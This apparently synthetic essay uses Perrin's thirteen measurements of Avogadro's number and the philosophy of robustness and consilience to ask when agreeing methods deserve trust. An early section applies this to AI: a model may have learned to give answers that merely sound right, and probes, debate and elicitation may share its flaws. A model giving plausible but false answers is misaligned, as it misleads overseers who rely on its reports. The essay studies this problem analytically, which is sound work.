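# Robustness analysis and consilience in science as a model for trusting AI

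## Trusting results that nobody can check

Robustness analysis means checking whether a result stays the same under different methods or assumptions. Scientists rely on it most when they cannot observe something directly. In 1913, when nobody could see a molecule, the French physicist Jean Perrin cited thirteen procedures that gave about the same figure for the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and he took their agreement as strong evidence that molecules exist. Consilience, an older and closely related idea, is the unexpected agreement of conclusions drawn from different classes of facts. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when either kind of agreement deserves trust. The question now applies to AI too, because people want to use AI models for work whose results they cannot verify.

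Suppose an AI system has written a program several million lines long, and a company wants to know whether the program contains a concealed weakness that an attacker could use. No team of engineers can read it all in the time available, so the company asks a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. The model answers that there is no such weakness. It may be mistaken. It may also have learned in training to give answers that sound right to people, whether or not they are right.

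So the company turns to elicitation methods, procedures for getting an AI model to reveal what it knows or to answer truthfully. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of these methods for tasks beyond human capability. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that truthfulness carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels, only properties such as consistency among the model's answers. The company tries one method from each family. It also asks the question in a hundred different wordings and counts the replies, has two copies of the model argue opposite sides, and fits a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes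 on the way to an answer). All five methods give the same answer, that there is no weakness. How much should their agreement increase the company's confidence in that answer?

The company needs these methods because it lacks the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the method being tested. The usual substitute is calibration, which means testing a method on cases with known answers before relying on it elsewhere. A chemist checks a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trusts it in a flask of unknown temperature. The company can similarly plant weaknesses in small programs and see which methods catch them. But the large program may differ from the small ones in a way that affects whether the methods work, and success on the small programs cannot show whether it does. Agreement among methods is appealing because it seems to supply some of the missing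 evidence.

### Whewell and the unexpected agreement of facts

The philosopher and scientist William Whewell named the "consilience of inductions" in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1840). An induction, in his sense, binds a set of facts together under a general idea. Consilience happens when an induction from one class of facts coincides with an induction from a quite different class. Whewell had noticed this in the best established theories.

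Newton's theory of gravitation was his main example. Kepler's third law of planetary motion relates the time a planet takes to go round the sun to its distance from the sun. Newton explained this law by supposing that the sun's attraction weakens with the square of the distance. The same supposition also explained Kepler's other two laws, which describe each planet's elliptical path and its changing speed along that path, although nobody had seen any connection among the three before. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from the small disturbances that the sun, moon and planets cause in one another's motions. It also explained a more remote phenomenon, the precession of the equinoxes, which is a slow drift in the direction of the earth's axis. This explanation needed no new assumption beyond the pull of the sun and moon on the parts of the earth.

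Whewell ranked this kind of success well above ordinary correct prediction. He pointed out that the ancient astronomers' system of circles moving on circles predicted eclipses correctly even though it misrepresented the structure of the heavens. Its defenders made it fit the observations by adding another circle for each new irregularity. He saw the same habit in the theory that light consists of material particles, which needed a new assumption for nearly every new optical effect. He thought a true theory gets simpler as it covers more facts, because it already contains the parts needed to explain them.

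This rests on a no-coincidence argument, the inference that a claim is true because the agreement would otherwise be an improbable accident. Whewell thought that a hypothesis adjusted to one class of facts could not exactly fit a different class by luck when the agreement was "unforeseen and uncontemplated". He also made a bolder, historical claim, which one good counterexample would refute. He said he knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false.

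### Levins's independent lies and Wimsatt's general account

More than a century later, the population biologist Richard Levins also looked to agreement between results, because he worried about models that everyone knew to be wrong. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that a faithful mathematical model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists have to simplify, and then they cannot tell whether a conclusion comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models lead to similar results, the biologist has what he called a robust theorem, one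 relatively free of the details of any single model.

*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, an essay on Levins, connects the phrase with older advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the truth where independent lies intersect.

Levins used three models to examine the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to live in a wide range of conditions or on a wide range of resources, and tend to keep several distinct forms in one population. One model has two sharply separate environments. Another has a continuous range of environments and gives the species a fixed total of fitness to spread across them. Both lead to the theorem, but Levins saw that both ignore inheritance and only work out what would be best for the population. So he built a third model with one gene in two variants, to see whether the rules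 of inheritance would prevent this result. With enough variety in the environment, the niche broadened there too. The third model is instructive because Levins chose it by looking for something the first two shared that could have made both wrong, and then varying it.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) denied his two critics' suspicion that he was proposing a way to reach truth without observation. Biologists use observation to choose the core assumption and the plausible alternatives around it, and again to test the predictions. Agreement among the models adds confidence that the conclusion follows from the core assumption, and a wider range of alternatives adds more. Believing the conclusion itself requires separate grounds for believing the core assumption.

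The philosopher William Wimsatt turned Levins's strategy into a general account of scientific method in a 1981 paper, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. In their introduction, they summarise his definition of a robust thing as one that remains invariant under several derivations that are at least partly independent. "Derivation" here covers measurements, experiments, mathematical proofs, psychological tests and the senses. Wimsatt observed that people can detect an object's shape by sight and touch but its colour by sight alone, and he thought it no accident that seventeenth-century philosophers placed shape in the object and colour in the perceiver.

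In Wimsatt's robustness analysis, the investigator analyses a variety of independent processes and looks for what stays the same across them. The investigator then works out how far the sameness extends, what conditions it depends on, and why it breaks down where it does. The purpose is to separate what is real from what a particular method has produced. Wimsatt warned that people often presume on thin evidence that their methods are independent. When they are wrong, the result is what he called illusory robustness. He thought that wrongly presuming independence led to a broad class of bad inferences in science.

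### Three situations that share a name

A drawback of Wimsatt's general account is that "robustness" now covers inferences that work differently. In *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, the philosopher Elena Castellani sorts these inferences by what varies and what the agreement is supposed to support. Her scheme helps to distinguish three situations that writers often conflate.

In one case, several procedures measure a single quantity. Perrin's figure for the number of molecules is the standard example. Whewell gave an earlier one, in which the physicist Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and found that it agreed very nearly with his earlier calculation from the colours of thin plates. This is triangulation, the use of different methods on one question to find out whether a result is an artefact of one of them. Agreement may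 show that the number is right. Whether it also supports the theory used in the calculations (that light is a wave, that matter consists of molecules) is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. Castellani treats support for the theory at a separate level from the measuring.

A hypothesis can also draw support from facts that are not measurements of the same thing. For example, no number has to match between the shape of a planet's orbit and the drift of the earth's axis, but they share an explanation. The principle is the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things equal. Castellani quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic statement that confirmation depends on the variety of the favourable evidence as well as its quantity.

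Levins's biologists, by contrast, derived one result from several models. At that stage they were not measuring a quantity or collecting evidence about nature, since models can agree perfectly about a population that doesn't exist. Their agreement bears first on what follows from their shared assumption, so Levins had to use observation to check both the assumption and the result.

The company with the suspect program is most like the people measuring one quantity, because it uses five procedures to answer one question. It also faces a version of the same two-step problem, because the five outputs are evidence about the state of the program only through what they show about what the model represents as true.

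### Agreement sought and agreement stumbled upon

Many writers today use "consilience" for any convergence of independent lines of evidence. Castellani thinks this usage loses Whewell's requirement that the coincidence be unexpected. People usually test for robustness on purpose, varying the instruments, parameters or assumptions to see whether the result survives. The agreement they find may be improbable and may call for an explanation, but they were looking for it.

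Modelling practice supports her view. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, describe a modeller who starts with one model, changes some feature and checks whether a given implication still follows. It would not count as robustness analysis to search two unrelated models, one of plasma in a fusion reactor and one of segregation in cities, for a shared implication.

Castellani's example of consilience comes from the early years of string theory, around 1970. The physicist Claud Lovelace was trying to deal with a troublesome singularity in a calculation and found that it pointed to a spacetime of 26 dimensions. Physicists working on a separate problem, the possible states of the same family of models, also arrived at 26. Nobody had set out to find extra dimensions, and the number seemed physically absurd, but researchers took it seriously because a few theoretical routes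 led to it. Castellani finds another mark of consilience here, which is that a small number of independent lines is enough because much of their persuasive force comes from surprise. The example also shows that agreement can persuade researchers without experimental evidence, since all the routes were theoretical and no experiment has detected the extra dimensions.

Whewell's remark about adjustment suggests why surprise should matter. Someone who expects two results to agree can keep correcting one of them until they do, perhaps without noticing, but this can't happen if nobody had the agreement in mind. Deliberate search, however, lets the investigator choose the next method because it lacks a feature that the earlier ones shared, as Levins's genetic model illustrates. The company that ran five elicitation methods was looking for agreement or disagreement from the start, so its result belongs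 under robustness by Castellani's distinction.

### Independence and shared flaws

All of these writers ask for independence, and the kind that matters is conditional independence: once we know whether the claim is true, learning one method's result doesn't help predict another's. Good methods should still agree most of the time, and this agreement is harmless because it arises from each method's tendency to find the truth.

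Suppose two doctors have to decide whether a patient has an infection, and the patient is in fact healthy. If one doctor examines a blood sample and the other an X-ray, a mistake by the first may give no reason to expect a mistake by the second. But if both examine the same contaminated blood sample, a mistake by one is a reason to expect a mistake by the other, because the contamination can mislead them both. This is true even if they use different tests and work in different hospitals. The contaminated sample is a shared flaw, which is a defect or false assumption common to several methods that can make them give the same wrong result.

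Alongside his robust theorem, Levins gave an example of one he called fragile, which says that species with a high natural rate of increase will have smaller populations on average. The result follows from a standard equation of population growth, and a colleague had shown that it also holds in a quite different system, with many predators and prey and no fixed ceiling on numbers. But in both models a high rate of increase also makes an overgrown population crash faster, a property that nobody had intended to build in and that real species may or may not have. Adding some outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result. Levins declined to assert the theorem as a biological fact.

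Calibration can sometimes expose a flaw of this kind. If both doctors diagnose a series of patients whose condition is already known, we can see how often each doctor is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same patients. The five elicitation methods all work on a single language model, so they may all have recovered a right answer from the model, or they may all have picked up something misleading in it. The company would see the same five answers in either case.

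## Perrin's measurements of the number of molecules

Perrin could not calibrate his methods, because nobody had ever counted the molecules in anything. He could only measure Avogadro's number by several methods and test, one at a time, the assumptions that some of them shared. Physicists now know the number very precisely, so we can calculate his errors and, in a few cases, identify their causes.

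### Why the number mattered

By 1900 chemists had been writing formulas in atoms for most of a century, and the kinetic theory explained the pressure and heat of a gas by the motion of its molecules. Many scientists still did not believe that atoms or molecules existed. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald preferred a physics of energy, which used only observable quantities, and Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, granted that Ostwald could fairly claim to use no hypotheses. Perrin (1926) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that other scholars saw no point in asking what lay beyond the senses. Klodian Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, argues that the two sides disagreed not only about the amount of evidence but also about whether physics needed unobservable things and what could confirm their existence.

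Chemistry could not settle the matter because it gave only the ratios between weights. A chemist could work out that a water molecule weighs eighteen times as much as a hydrogen atom, but not what either weighs. Perrin pointed out that all the laws and formulas of chemistry would stay the same if every atom became a thousand times smaller. To establish that atoms exist, he needed their actual weights.

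According to Avogadro's hypothesis, equal volumes of any two gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. So any gas that fills the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen under the same conditions contains the same number of molecules as the hydrogen. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, Perrin (1910) proposed calling this number, N, Avogadro's constant. Anyone who knows N can find the weight of any molecule by division. A water molecule weighs 18/N grams, and an oxygen molecule weighs 32/N grams.

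The kinetic theory had already yielded estimates of N ranging from about 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²², but Perrin did not find them convincing on their own. Coko reports that he conceded in 1901 that it was unremarkable for the theory's hypotheses to explain facts that physicists had designed them to explain. The estimates would carry more weight if a quite different phenomenon led to a similar number.

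Under a microscope, tiny grains in water move constantly and irregularly. The botanist Robert Brown described this Brownian movement in 1827. Later in the century, the French physicist Léon Gouy ruled out the obvious outside causes, in work that Perrin (1909) summarised in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*. The grains moved just as much at night in a country basement as by day near a busy street, so passing traffic was not shaking them. Gouy cut the light a thousandfold and their movement did not change. Neighbouring grains also moved independently of each other, which they would not do if a current were carrying them. Perrin inferred that the liquid must consist of moving parts. To identify those parts with the molecules of the kinetic theory, he had to show that the movement agreed quantitatively with that theory.

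### How the grains thin out with height

Air is thinner on a mountain than at sea level. Perrin guessed that grains suspended in water would become sparser with height in the same way, as if each grain were a giant molecule.

His reasoning starts from a thin horizontal slice of the liquid. The grains are slightly more crowded at the bottom of the slice than at the top, so their collisions produce a slightly greater pressure from below. Once the grains have settled into a steady arrangement, this difference in pressure exactly supports the weight of the grains in the slice, less the buoyancy of the water. Summing over all the slices between two levels gives the formula that Perrin used:

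(RT/N) × ln(n₀/n) = (4/3)πa³ × (Δ − δ) × g × h

n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at a lower and an upper level, h is the height between the levels, and ln is the natural logarithm. a is the radius of a grain, Δ is its density, and δ is the density of the liquid. T is the absolute temperature, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the gas constant, which physicists already knew from ordinary gases. The right-hand side is the work needed to lift one grain through the height h. The left-hand side is based on the large assumption that a visible grain has the same average energy of motion as a single molecule at the same temperature. Given that assumption, N is the only unknown.

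The calculation uses the cube of the radius, so Perrin needed grains of nearly equal size. He made them from gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolours, and sorted them by spinning them repeatedly in a centrifuge. His most careful sorting took several months of daily work and yielded a few tenths of a gram of usable grains from a kilogram of gamboge.

Perrin sealed a drop of the suspension in a cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and focused his microscope on one thin layer at a time. Hundreds of grains were moving in and out of view, too many to count, so he blocked most of the field with foil that had a needle hole in it. Through the hole he saw at most five or six grains, and he noted the number at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds. In one sample of fifty readings at each of two levels 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, his counts total 106 grains at the lower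 level and 46 at the upper. The distribution settled in about three hours and was practically the same after fifteen days. Microbes sometimes got into the cell and stirred up the grains, but the original distribution came back after Perrin waited two or three days for the microbes to starve.

In the series he considered his most accurate, the grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres and were 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre denser than the water, at 20 °C. He counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last, and found concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The concentration fell by roughly half at each step, as the formula requires.

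N follows from the lowest and highest levels, which are 90 micrometres apart:

- The volume of a grain is (4/3)π × (0.212 × 10⁻⁶)³, or 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres.
- Multiplying by the density difference (206.7 kilograms per cubic metre) and by g (9.81) gives an effective weight of 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons.
- Lifting the grain 90 micrometres therefore takes 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- RT is 8.314 × 293, or 2,436 joules, and ln(100/12) is 2.12.
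- N is 2,436 × 2.12 divided by 7.28 × 10⁻²¹, which is about 70.9 × 10²².

Perrin published 70.5 × 10²². Rounding in the last concentration could more than account for the difference. Both figures are about 17% above the modern value, 60.2 × 10²².

By 1926 Perrin and his collaborators had varied the mass of the grains fifty-fold, replaced gamboge with another resin called mastic, and worked at temperatures from −9 °C to 60 °C. They also replaced water with sugar solution and with glycerol. The mastic grains were lighter than the glycerol, so they gathered at the top. Perrin reported that all these suspensions gave the same N within the possible errors, and that his best value was 68 × 10²².

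### How far the grains travel and how much they turn

The arrangement by height depends on where the grains settle, not on how fast they get there. Albert Einstein and the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski had separately worked out a theory of how the grains move, which gave another way to find N.

A grain's speed was no use for this purpose. The shorter the interval between two observations, the more erratically the apparent direction changes, so the observer never sees a stretch of path smooth enough to time. Einstein and Smoluchowski used the straight line between a grain's position at the start of an interval and its position at the end. On average the square of this displacement grows in proportion to the time, so a grain gets only twice as far in four times as long. Along one horizontal direction, the mean square displacement is

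⟨x²⟩ = (RT/N) × t / (3πaζ)

where t is the time and ζ is the viscosity of the liquid. Einstein derived it by considering a suspension that has settled into its steady arrangement. At every level, as many grains sink under their own weight as wander upwards from the crowded layers below. The rate of wandering depends on N. To get the rate of sinking he used Stokes's law, which gives the drag on a sphere moving at speed v through a liquid as 6πaζv.

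Perrin now had the spheres of known radius that the formula required. He watched a grain through a camera lucida, which shows the microscope image and a sheet of paper together, and marked the grain's position at the start and end of each interval, for example one minute. He averaged the squares of many displacements to get ⟨x²⟩, then calculated N from the rearranged formula, N = RTt / (3πaζ⟨x²⟩). According to the editorial account in the Einstein Papers, *Brownian Motion*, earlier results by Victor Henri had conflicted with Einstein's formula, while the new ones agreed with it very well. Perrin and his collaborators varied the size of the grains by a factor of 70,000 and the viscosity by a factor of 125. Their values of N ran from 55 × 10²² to 72 × 10²², and his most careful set gave 69 × 10²².

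A grain also turns as it moves. For the angle θ through which it turns about one axis, Einstein obtained

⟨θ²⟩ = (RT/N) × t / (4πa³ζ)

Calculating N from the rotation of grains requires a further assumption, that a grain has as much energy of rotation, on average, as energy of travel. A sphere one micrometre across should turn about 8° in a hundredth of a second, which is far too fast to follow. The mean square rotation is inversely proportional to the cube of the radius, so a sphere thirteen times wider turns nearly fifty times less in the same interval, or about 13° in a minute in water. Perrin made mastic spheres of that size, and tiny bubbles in some of them showed which way they were facing. But such heavy spheres sank to the bottom, which disturbed their movement. He tried dissolving various substances in the water to make it as dense as the spheres, and nearly all of them except urea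 made the spheres clump together. In a 27% urea solution he took about 200 rather rough measurements of angle and obtained N = 65 × 10²². Einstein wrote to him in November 1909 that he would not have thought the measurement feasible, and that he had regarded the rotation formula as "only a pretty trifle".

### The other determinations

The oldest method used the viscosity of gases. A gas resists flow because its molecules carry momentum from one layer to another, and they carry more the farther they travel between collisions. James Clerk Maxwell could therefore calculate the average distance between collisions from the viscosity. That distance determines the total area the molecules present to one another, which is proportional to Nd² for molecules of diameter d. Their total volume, proportional to Nd³, can be estimated from how the gas departs from the ideal gas laws, using Johannes van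 der Waals's equation. The two quantities together give N, since (Nd²)³ divided by (Nd³)² is N. Raising them to these powers also magnifies errors, so a 10% error in the area becomes a 33% error in N. Perrin thought this method could be wrong by 40% even with perfect measurements, because it relied on assumptions that physicists knew were inexact.

Scattered light provides another way to measure N. A perfectly uniform gas would not scatter sunlight sideways, but molecules are always slightly more crowded in some places than in others, and this unevenness is greater when the molecules are fewer and larger. The brightness of the blue sky therefore depends on N, as does critical opalescence, the cloudiness of a fluid near the temperature and pressure at which its liquid and gas forms become indistinguishable.

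Black-body radiation is the light that comes from a small opening in a hot furnace. The formula for how its intensity varies with wavelength contains R/N, so anyone who measures the spectrum can calculate N.

N can also be calculated using electrolysis, the chemical separation of substances by an electric current. Chemists knew the total charge that passes when a current releases one gram of hydrogen. If each hydrogen ion carries one elementary charge e, then N is that total divided by e. Experimenters measured e using tiny charged droplets in a gas, since each droplet's charge is a whole multiple of e. They calculated each droplet's size from how fast it fell, again using Stokes's law.

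Radioactivity let physicists count atoms singly. Radium throws out alpha particles, which turn into ordinary helium atoms, and each one makes a flash where it strikes a suitable screen. Perrin described four ways to obtain N from them:

- Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger divided the total charge in a beam by the number of particles and got 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units for each. An alpha particle carries two elementary charges, so e is half that figure, and N is 62 × 10²².
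- A gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles a second and produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium in a year. Dividing a year's particles by the volume gives the number of atoms in any volume of helium, and so N = 62 × 10²². Marie Curie and André Debierne repeated the measurement with polonium and got 65 × 10²².
- Each particle marks the disappearance of one radium atom. About 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of any quantity of radium decays in a second, so N × 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ must equal the number of particles that 226.5 grams emit in a second. This gives 71 × 10²².
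- The heat that radium gives off is nearly all energy of motion from the particles. Given their number and speeds, the heat yields the mass of one helium atom, and N comes to about 60 × 10²².

### The thirteen values

Perrin collected his results in one table at the end of *Les Atomes* (1913, reprinted 2012). The last column here compares each result with the modern value of 6.022 × 10²³.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | Difference from 60.2 |
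|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% |
| Brownian movement: distribution by height | 68.3 | +13% |
| Brownian movement: displacements | 68.8 | +14% |
| Brownian movement: rotations | 65 | +8% |
| Brownian movement: diffusion | 69 | +15% |
| Critical opalescence | 75 | +25% |
| Blue of the sky | 60 | less than 1% low |
| Black-body spectrum | 64 | +6% |
| Charge on droplets | 68 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: charge of the particles | 62.5 | +4% |
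| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 60 | less than 1% low |

The entries for radioactivity match the body of the book apart from small adjustments. The value of N from the charge of the particles is 62 in the text and 62.5 in the table, and the 64 for helium lies between the radium and polonium results. *Les Atomes* gives the heat of radium as 120 calories per gram per hour, while the English translation gives 130. That difference should change N by 8%, yet both versions put N near 60, so one of them probably contains an error.

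The highest value is only a quarter above the lowest, which is impressive agreement for a quantity that could have had almost any value. Perrin concluded that the reality of molecules was close to certain, though philosophers have since interpreted this inference in conflicting ways. He also noted that eliminating N from his thirteen equations leaves twelve relations between observable quantities. A physicist who measured the light from a furnace containing molten iron could use these relations to catch a mistake by a colleague who was tracking grains under a microscope.

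Still, eleven of the thirteen values are too high, and the other two are low by only a fraction of a percent. Their average is 66.0, almost 10% above the true figure. If the thirteen errors had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, the average of values this spread out would usually have been within about 2.5 of the true figure, but it was off by nearly 6. Some of the methods must have been biased upward, whether for a common reason or for separate ones.

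Perrin's confidence in a method was also a poor guide to its accuracy. He distrusted the gas viscosity method, which came within 3% of the correct value. In 1909 he wrote that the height method was capable of unlimited precision. In 1926 he put its accuracy so far at a few percent, but the value he gave then was 13% too high.

### The inputs that the methods shared

The radius of the grains is the most obvious possible source of a shared error in the Brownian values. It appears cubed in the height and rotation formulas and to the first power in the displacement and diffusion formulas. Perrin therefore measured it in several ways. One was to time the fall of the grains and apply Stokes's law. Another was to let a droplet of the suspension dry on a slide, where the grains drew together into rows, and measure the rows.

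Perrin's third way of measuring the grains' radius relied on his chance discovery that grains in slightly acid water stick to glass as soon as they touch it. He diluted a suspension containing a known weight of resin, waited for the grains to stick, and counted them in marked squares. He divided the weight of resin by the number of grains to get the weight of one grain, then used the grain's density to calculate its radius. A count of 11,000 grains gave a radius of 0.212 micrometres, and Stokes's law gave 0.213.

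That comparison also tested Stokes's law. The law describes a large sphere falling steadily, and it was not obvious that it would hold for a tiny grain that the liquid constantly knocks about. The displacement and diffusion formulas use the law, as does the calculation of the charged droplets' size, and Einstein's rotation formula uses a similar result for the drag on a turning sphere. If the law had failed for small grains, the error could have distorted several of the thirteen values at once. But the counted radius does not depend on the law, and the two radii matched to within half a percent. With a counted radius, the height method does not need Stokes's law.

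The assumption about energy was harder to isolate. If grains had 10% less energy than molecules, all the Brownian values of N would be too high by the same proportion and would still agree with each other. Perrin's use of different grain sizes gave some protection, since one might expect the error to differ between light and heavy grains. The helium measurement was a stronger check, because it needs only a count of particles, a volume of gas and Avogadro's hypothesis. Coko also stresses that the gas viscosity and height methods rested on different supporting assumptions, although both belonged to the kinetic theory.

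Perrin found a cause for part of the displacement error. His most careful measurements were of grains that started 6 micrometres above the bottom of the cell. His student René Costantin later worked with preparations only a few micrometres thick and noticed that a nearby wall slows the grains. Slower movement means a smaller ⟨x²⟩ and so a larger N. Perrin reported in his Nobel lecture that N fell from 69 × 10²² to 64 × 10²² when they measured well away from the walls.

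The wall cannot explain why the height method also gave too high a value. It slows the grains, so they take longer to reach their steady arrangement, but the arrangement is the same. In 1926 Perrin still gave 68 × 10²² for this method. The close match in his table between 68.3 for height and 68.8 for displacement was therefore partly luck, because the wall had raised only the displacement value, bringing it up to the height value.

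An error in the radius could have affected both values. If Perrin's radii were 4% too small, this alone would raise the height value by about 13%, which is its whole error. It would raise the displacement value by only 4%, which would account for most of the error that remained after Costantin's correction. This calculation doesn't establish that the radii were wrong, and the agreement of the two radius measurements is evidence against it. But the height method was so sensitive that an error of nine millionths of a millimetre in the radius would have been enough to produce the 13% error.

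The four radioactive methods shared an input of their own, the number of alpha particles, and N is proportional to it in each. Perrin acknowledged that a flash on the screen might not correspond exactly to one particle. Rutherford and Geiger addressed this doubt by also counting the particles electrically, from the jerks they caused in an instrument's needle, and the two counts were equal. Perrin also doubted Erich Regener's measurement of the elementary charge, 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ units from polonium, because the recoiling remains of the polonium atoms might have added charge without making flashes. His objection was reasonable, although Regener's figure was almost exactly right.

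Modern data make it possible to trace the errors in two of Perrin's values from radioactivity. Radium emits about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ particles per gram per second, so Rutherford's figure was about 7% low. Counting in two ways could not have revealed an error such as a mistake in the weight of the radium, since both counts would have been divided by the same wrong weight. The half-life of radium, the time in which half of it decays, is about 1,600 years, but Perrin used 2,000. That made his value from the loss of radium about 25% too high, and the low particle count reduced the error to 17%. In the helium measurement, the volume of gas was also too low, at 39 cubic millimetres where the modern figures imply 43. The low count and the low volume nearly cancelled, so the result was within about 2% of the true value.

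## What the agreement among Perrin's values proved

When the physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen presented Perrin's Nobel Prize in 1926, he credited Perrin with ending the long dispute over whether molecules exist. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, point out that the speech concentrated on Perrin's three experiments with Brownian movement, so even his admirers did not always treat the thirteen values as his most important evidence. Philosophers still disagree about what persuaded people, and whether it should have. Several mediocre methods can earn trust by giving the same answer if the agreement made Perrin's case convincing, but not if the quality of single experiments did.

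### Agreement as the sign of a common cause

The philosopher Wesley Salmon credited the agreement among Perrin's values with making the case for atoms. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, quotes the core of his argument. If atoms, molecules and ions did not exist, the different experiments would be unrelated, and their matching numbers would be an astonishing coincidence. Salmon concluded that the experiments are connected because they all depend on the same tiny particles.

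Independent methods can still give connected results, because conditional independence allows a connection through the truth. For example, a blood test and an X-ray may agree because the patient has an infection.

But a shared flaw is also a common cause, and agreement alone cannot show which common cause produced it. Salmon's best defence is the variety of Perrin's phenomena. A mistake about the radius of the grains could distort the four Brownian values, but it could not affect the values calculated from the colour of the sky or the helium from radium.

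Ian Hacking developed a similar argument from coincidence, mainly about microscopes. Small dense spots in blood platelets show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work on different physical principles. Hacking thought it would be absurd to suppose that two unrelated processes had produced the same false pattern. The argument supports believing that the spots are real, even if nobody knows what they are. Mayo notes that Hacking connected this argument with Perrin's case. Hacking also had a more famous test of reality, which Chen and Hricko quote: "If you can spray them, then they are real." Perrin never manipulated single molecules in that way, so on Hacking's terms the argument that molecules are real would have to rest on the coincidence.

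### What Perrin used the agreement for

Coko (2019), in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, defends the agreement among Perrin's values as evidence by following his work in chronological order. Elsewhere, Coko complains that philosophers usually start from the finished argument in English translation and pick out the parts that suit them.

Coko explains that in early 1908 Perrin wanted to know whether a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and was not yet collecting values of N. He calculated the grain's energy from the height experiments and the molecule's from the kinetic theory, using a value of N near 70 × 10²² that came from the viscosity of gases. The two energies were almost equal. When he assumed they were exactly equal, N came to 67 × 10²². Perrin remarked that the height experiments could have given any result from zero to infinity.

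The agreement among Perrin's values supported the assumptions behind his calculations as well as the value of Avogadro's number. The height calculation depended on several unproven assumptions, such as the equal sharing of energy between grains and molecules. A critic could doubt the result because of the assumptions, and Perrin could not defend the assumptions by pointing to the result. Coko argues that no single determination could resolve this circularity. Agreement between two determinations with different assumptions could, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if both sets of assumptions were badly wrong and still led to the same value.

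By the end of 1908 Perrin could compare his figure with results from other phenomena. Measurements of the electron's charge at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge put N between 43 × 10²² and 96 × 10²², and Rutherford's work on radioactivity put it between 62 × 10²² and 77 × 10²². From black-body radiation, Max Planck had calculated 61 × 10²² and Hendrik Lorentz 77 × 10²². The agreement was loose by modern standards, but Perrin considered himself lucky that most of the researchers had worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, and so could not have adjusted their figures to agree, even unconsciously. Coko calls this genetic independence and distinguishes it from the use of different theoretical assumptions.

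Coko also credits Perrin for dealing with conflicting results. When Victor Henri's film measurements contradicted Einstein's displacement formula in 1908, Perrin trusted his height experiments and suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He and his students then tested the formula on grains of known radius. After measuring about 3,000 displacements, they obtained 70.5 × 10²², the same value as in the height experiments.

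That exact match is somewhat suspicious. Both figures were 17% too high, and the people measuring the displacements already knew the value from the height experiments, so the two results lacked the genetic independence that Coko considers important. In Perrin's favour, he had doubted the formula and was surprised when it worked.

Coko's history also helps critics of the argument from agreement, since it shows that Perrin thought he had settled the cause of Brownian movement before he had most of the thirteen values. Coko can answer that the height experiments persuaded Perrin because they too showed an agreement, between the behavior of grains in water and the theory of gases.

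### Ruling out accidents and finding a cause

*Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence* (Mayo, 1986) examines Nancy Cartwright's view that the agreement proved less. She distrusted the inference that a theory is true because it explains things well, since a rival theory might explain them equally well. She thought causes were different. If too much water has turned a lemon tree's leaves yellow, the water must exist, and a gardener can test the diagnosis by draining the pot.

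On her reading, any one of the thirteen phenomena would have been enough if Perrin had been sure how molecules produced it. He was not sure, so he used the agreement to rule out experimental artefacts. He could then infer the most probable cause of what he observed without having to believe any complete theory of molecules.

Mayo objects that ruling out an accident does not identify a cause. She imagines photographs that always show a halo around one person's head. The halo appears with different cameras and in different laboratories, so it does not come from a pinhole in a film box or grease on a lens. But it could still come from a mirror or a stained-glass window, and nobody should conclude that the person has psychic powers. Similarly, the agreement among the thirteen values shows that something systematic links the phenomena, but this does not establish that molecules are the cause.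 To infer molecules, Cartwright has to deal with rival explanations, just like the theorists she criticises.

This objection has some historical support. Scientists had similar estimates of molecular quantities long before Perrin, and some thought the estimates showed that attraction and repulsion between molecules, rather than random collisions, moved the grains. Defenders of agreement can reply that the early estimates came mainly from the kinetic theory itself, so they lacked the variety that Perrin later had.

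### Severe tests of Brownian movement

Mayo thinks Cartwright can avoid the problem by requiring that the evidence be very likely if the proposed cause is at work and very unlikely if it is not. In her later book, Mayo calls tests that meet this standard severe, and she finds them in Perrin's study of the grains.

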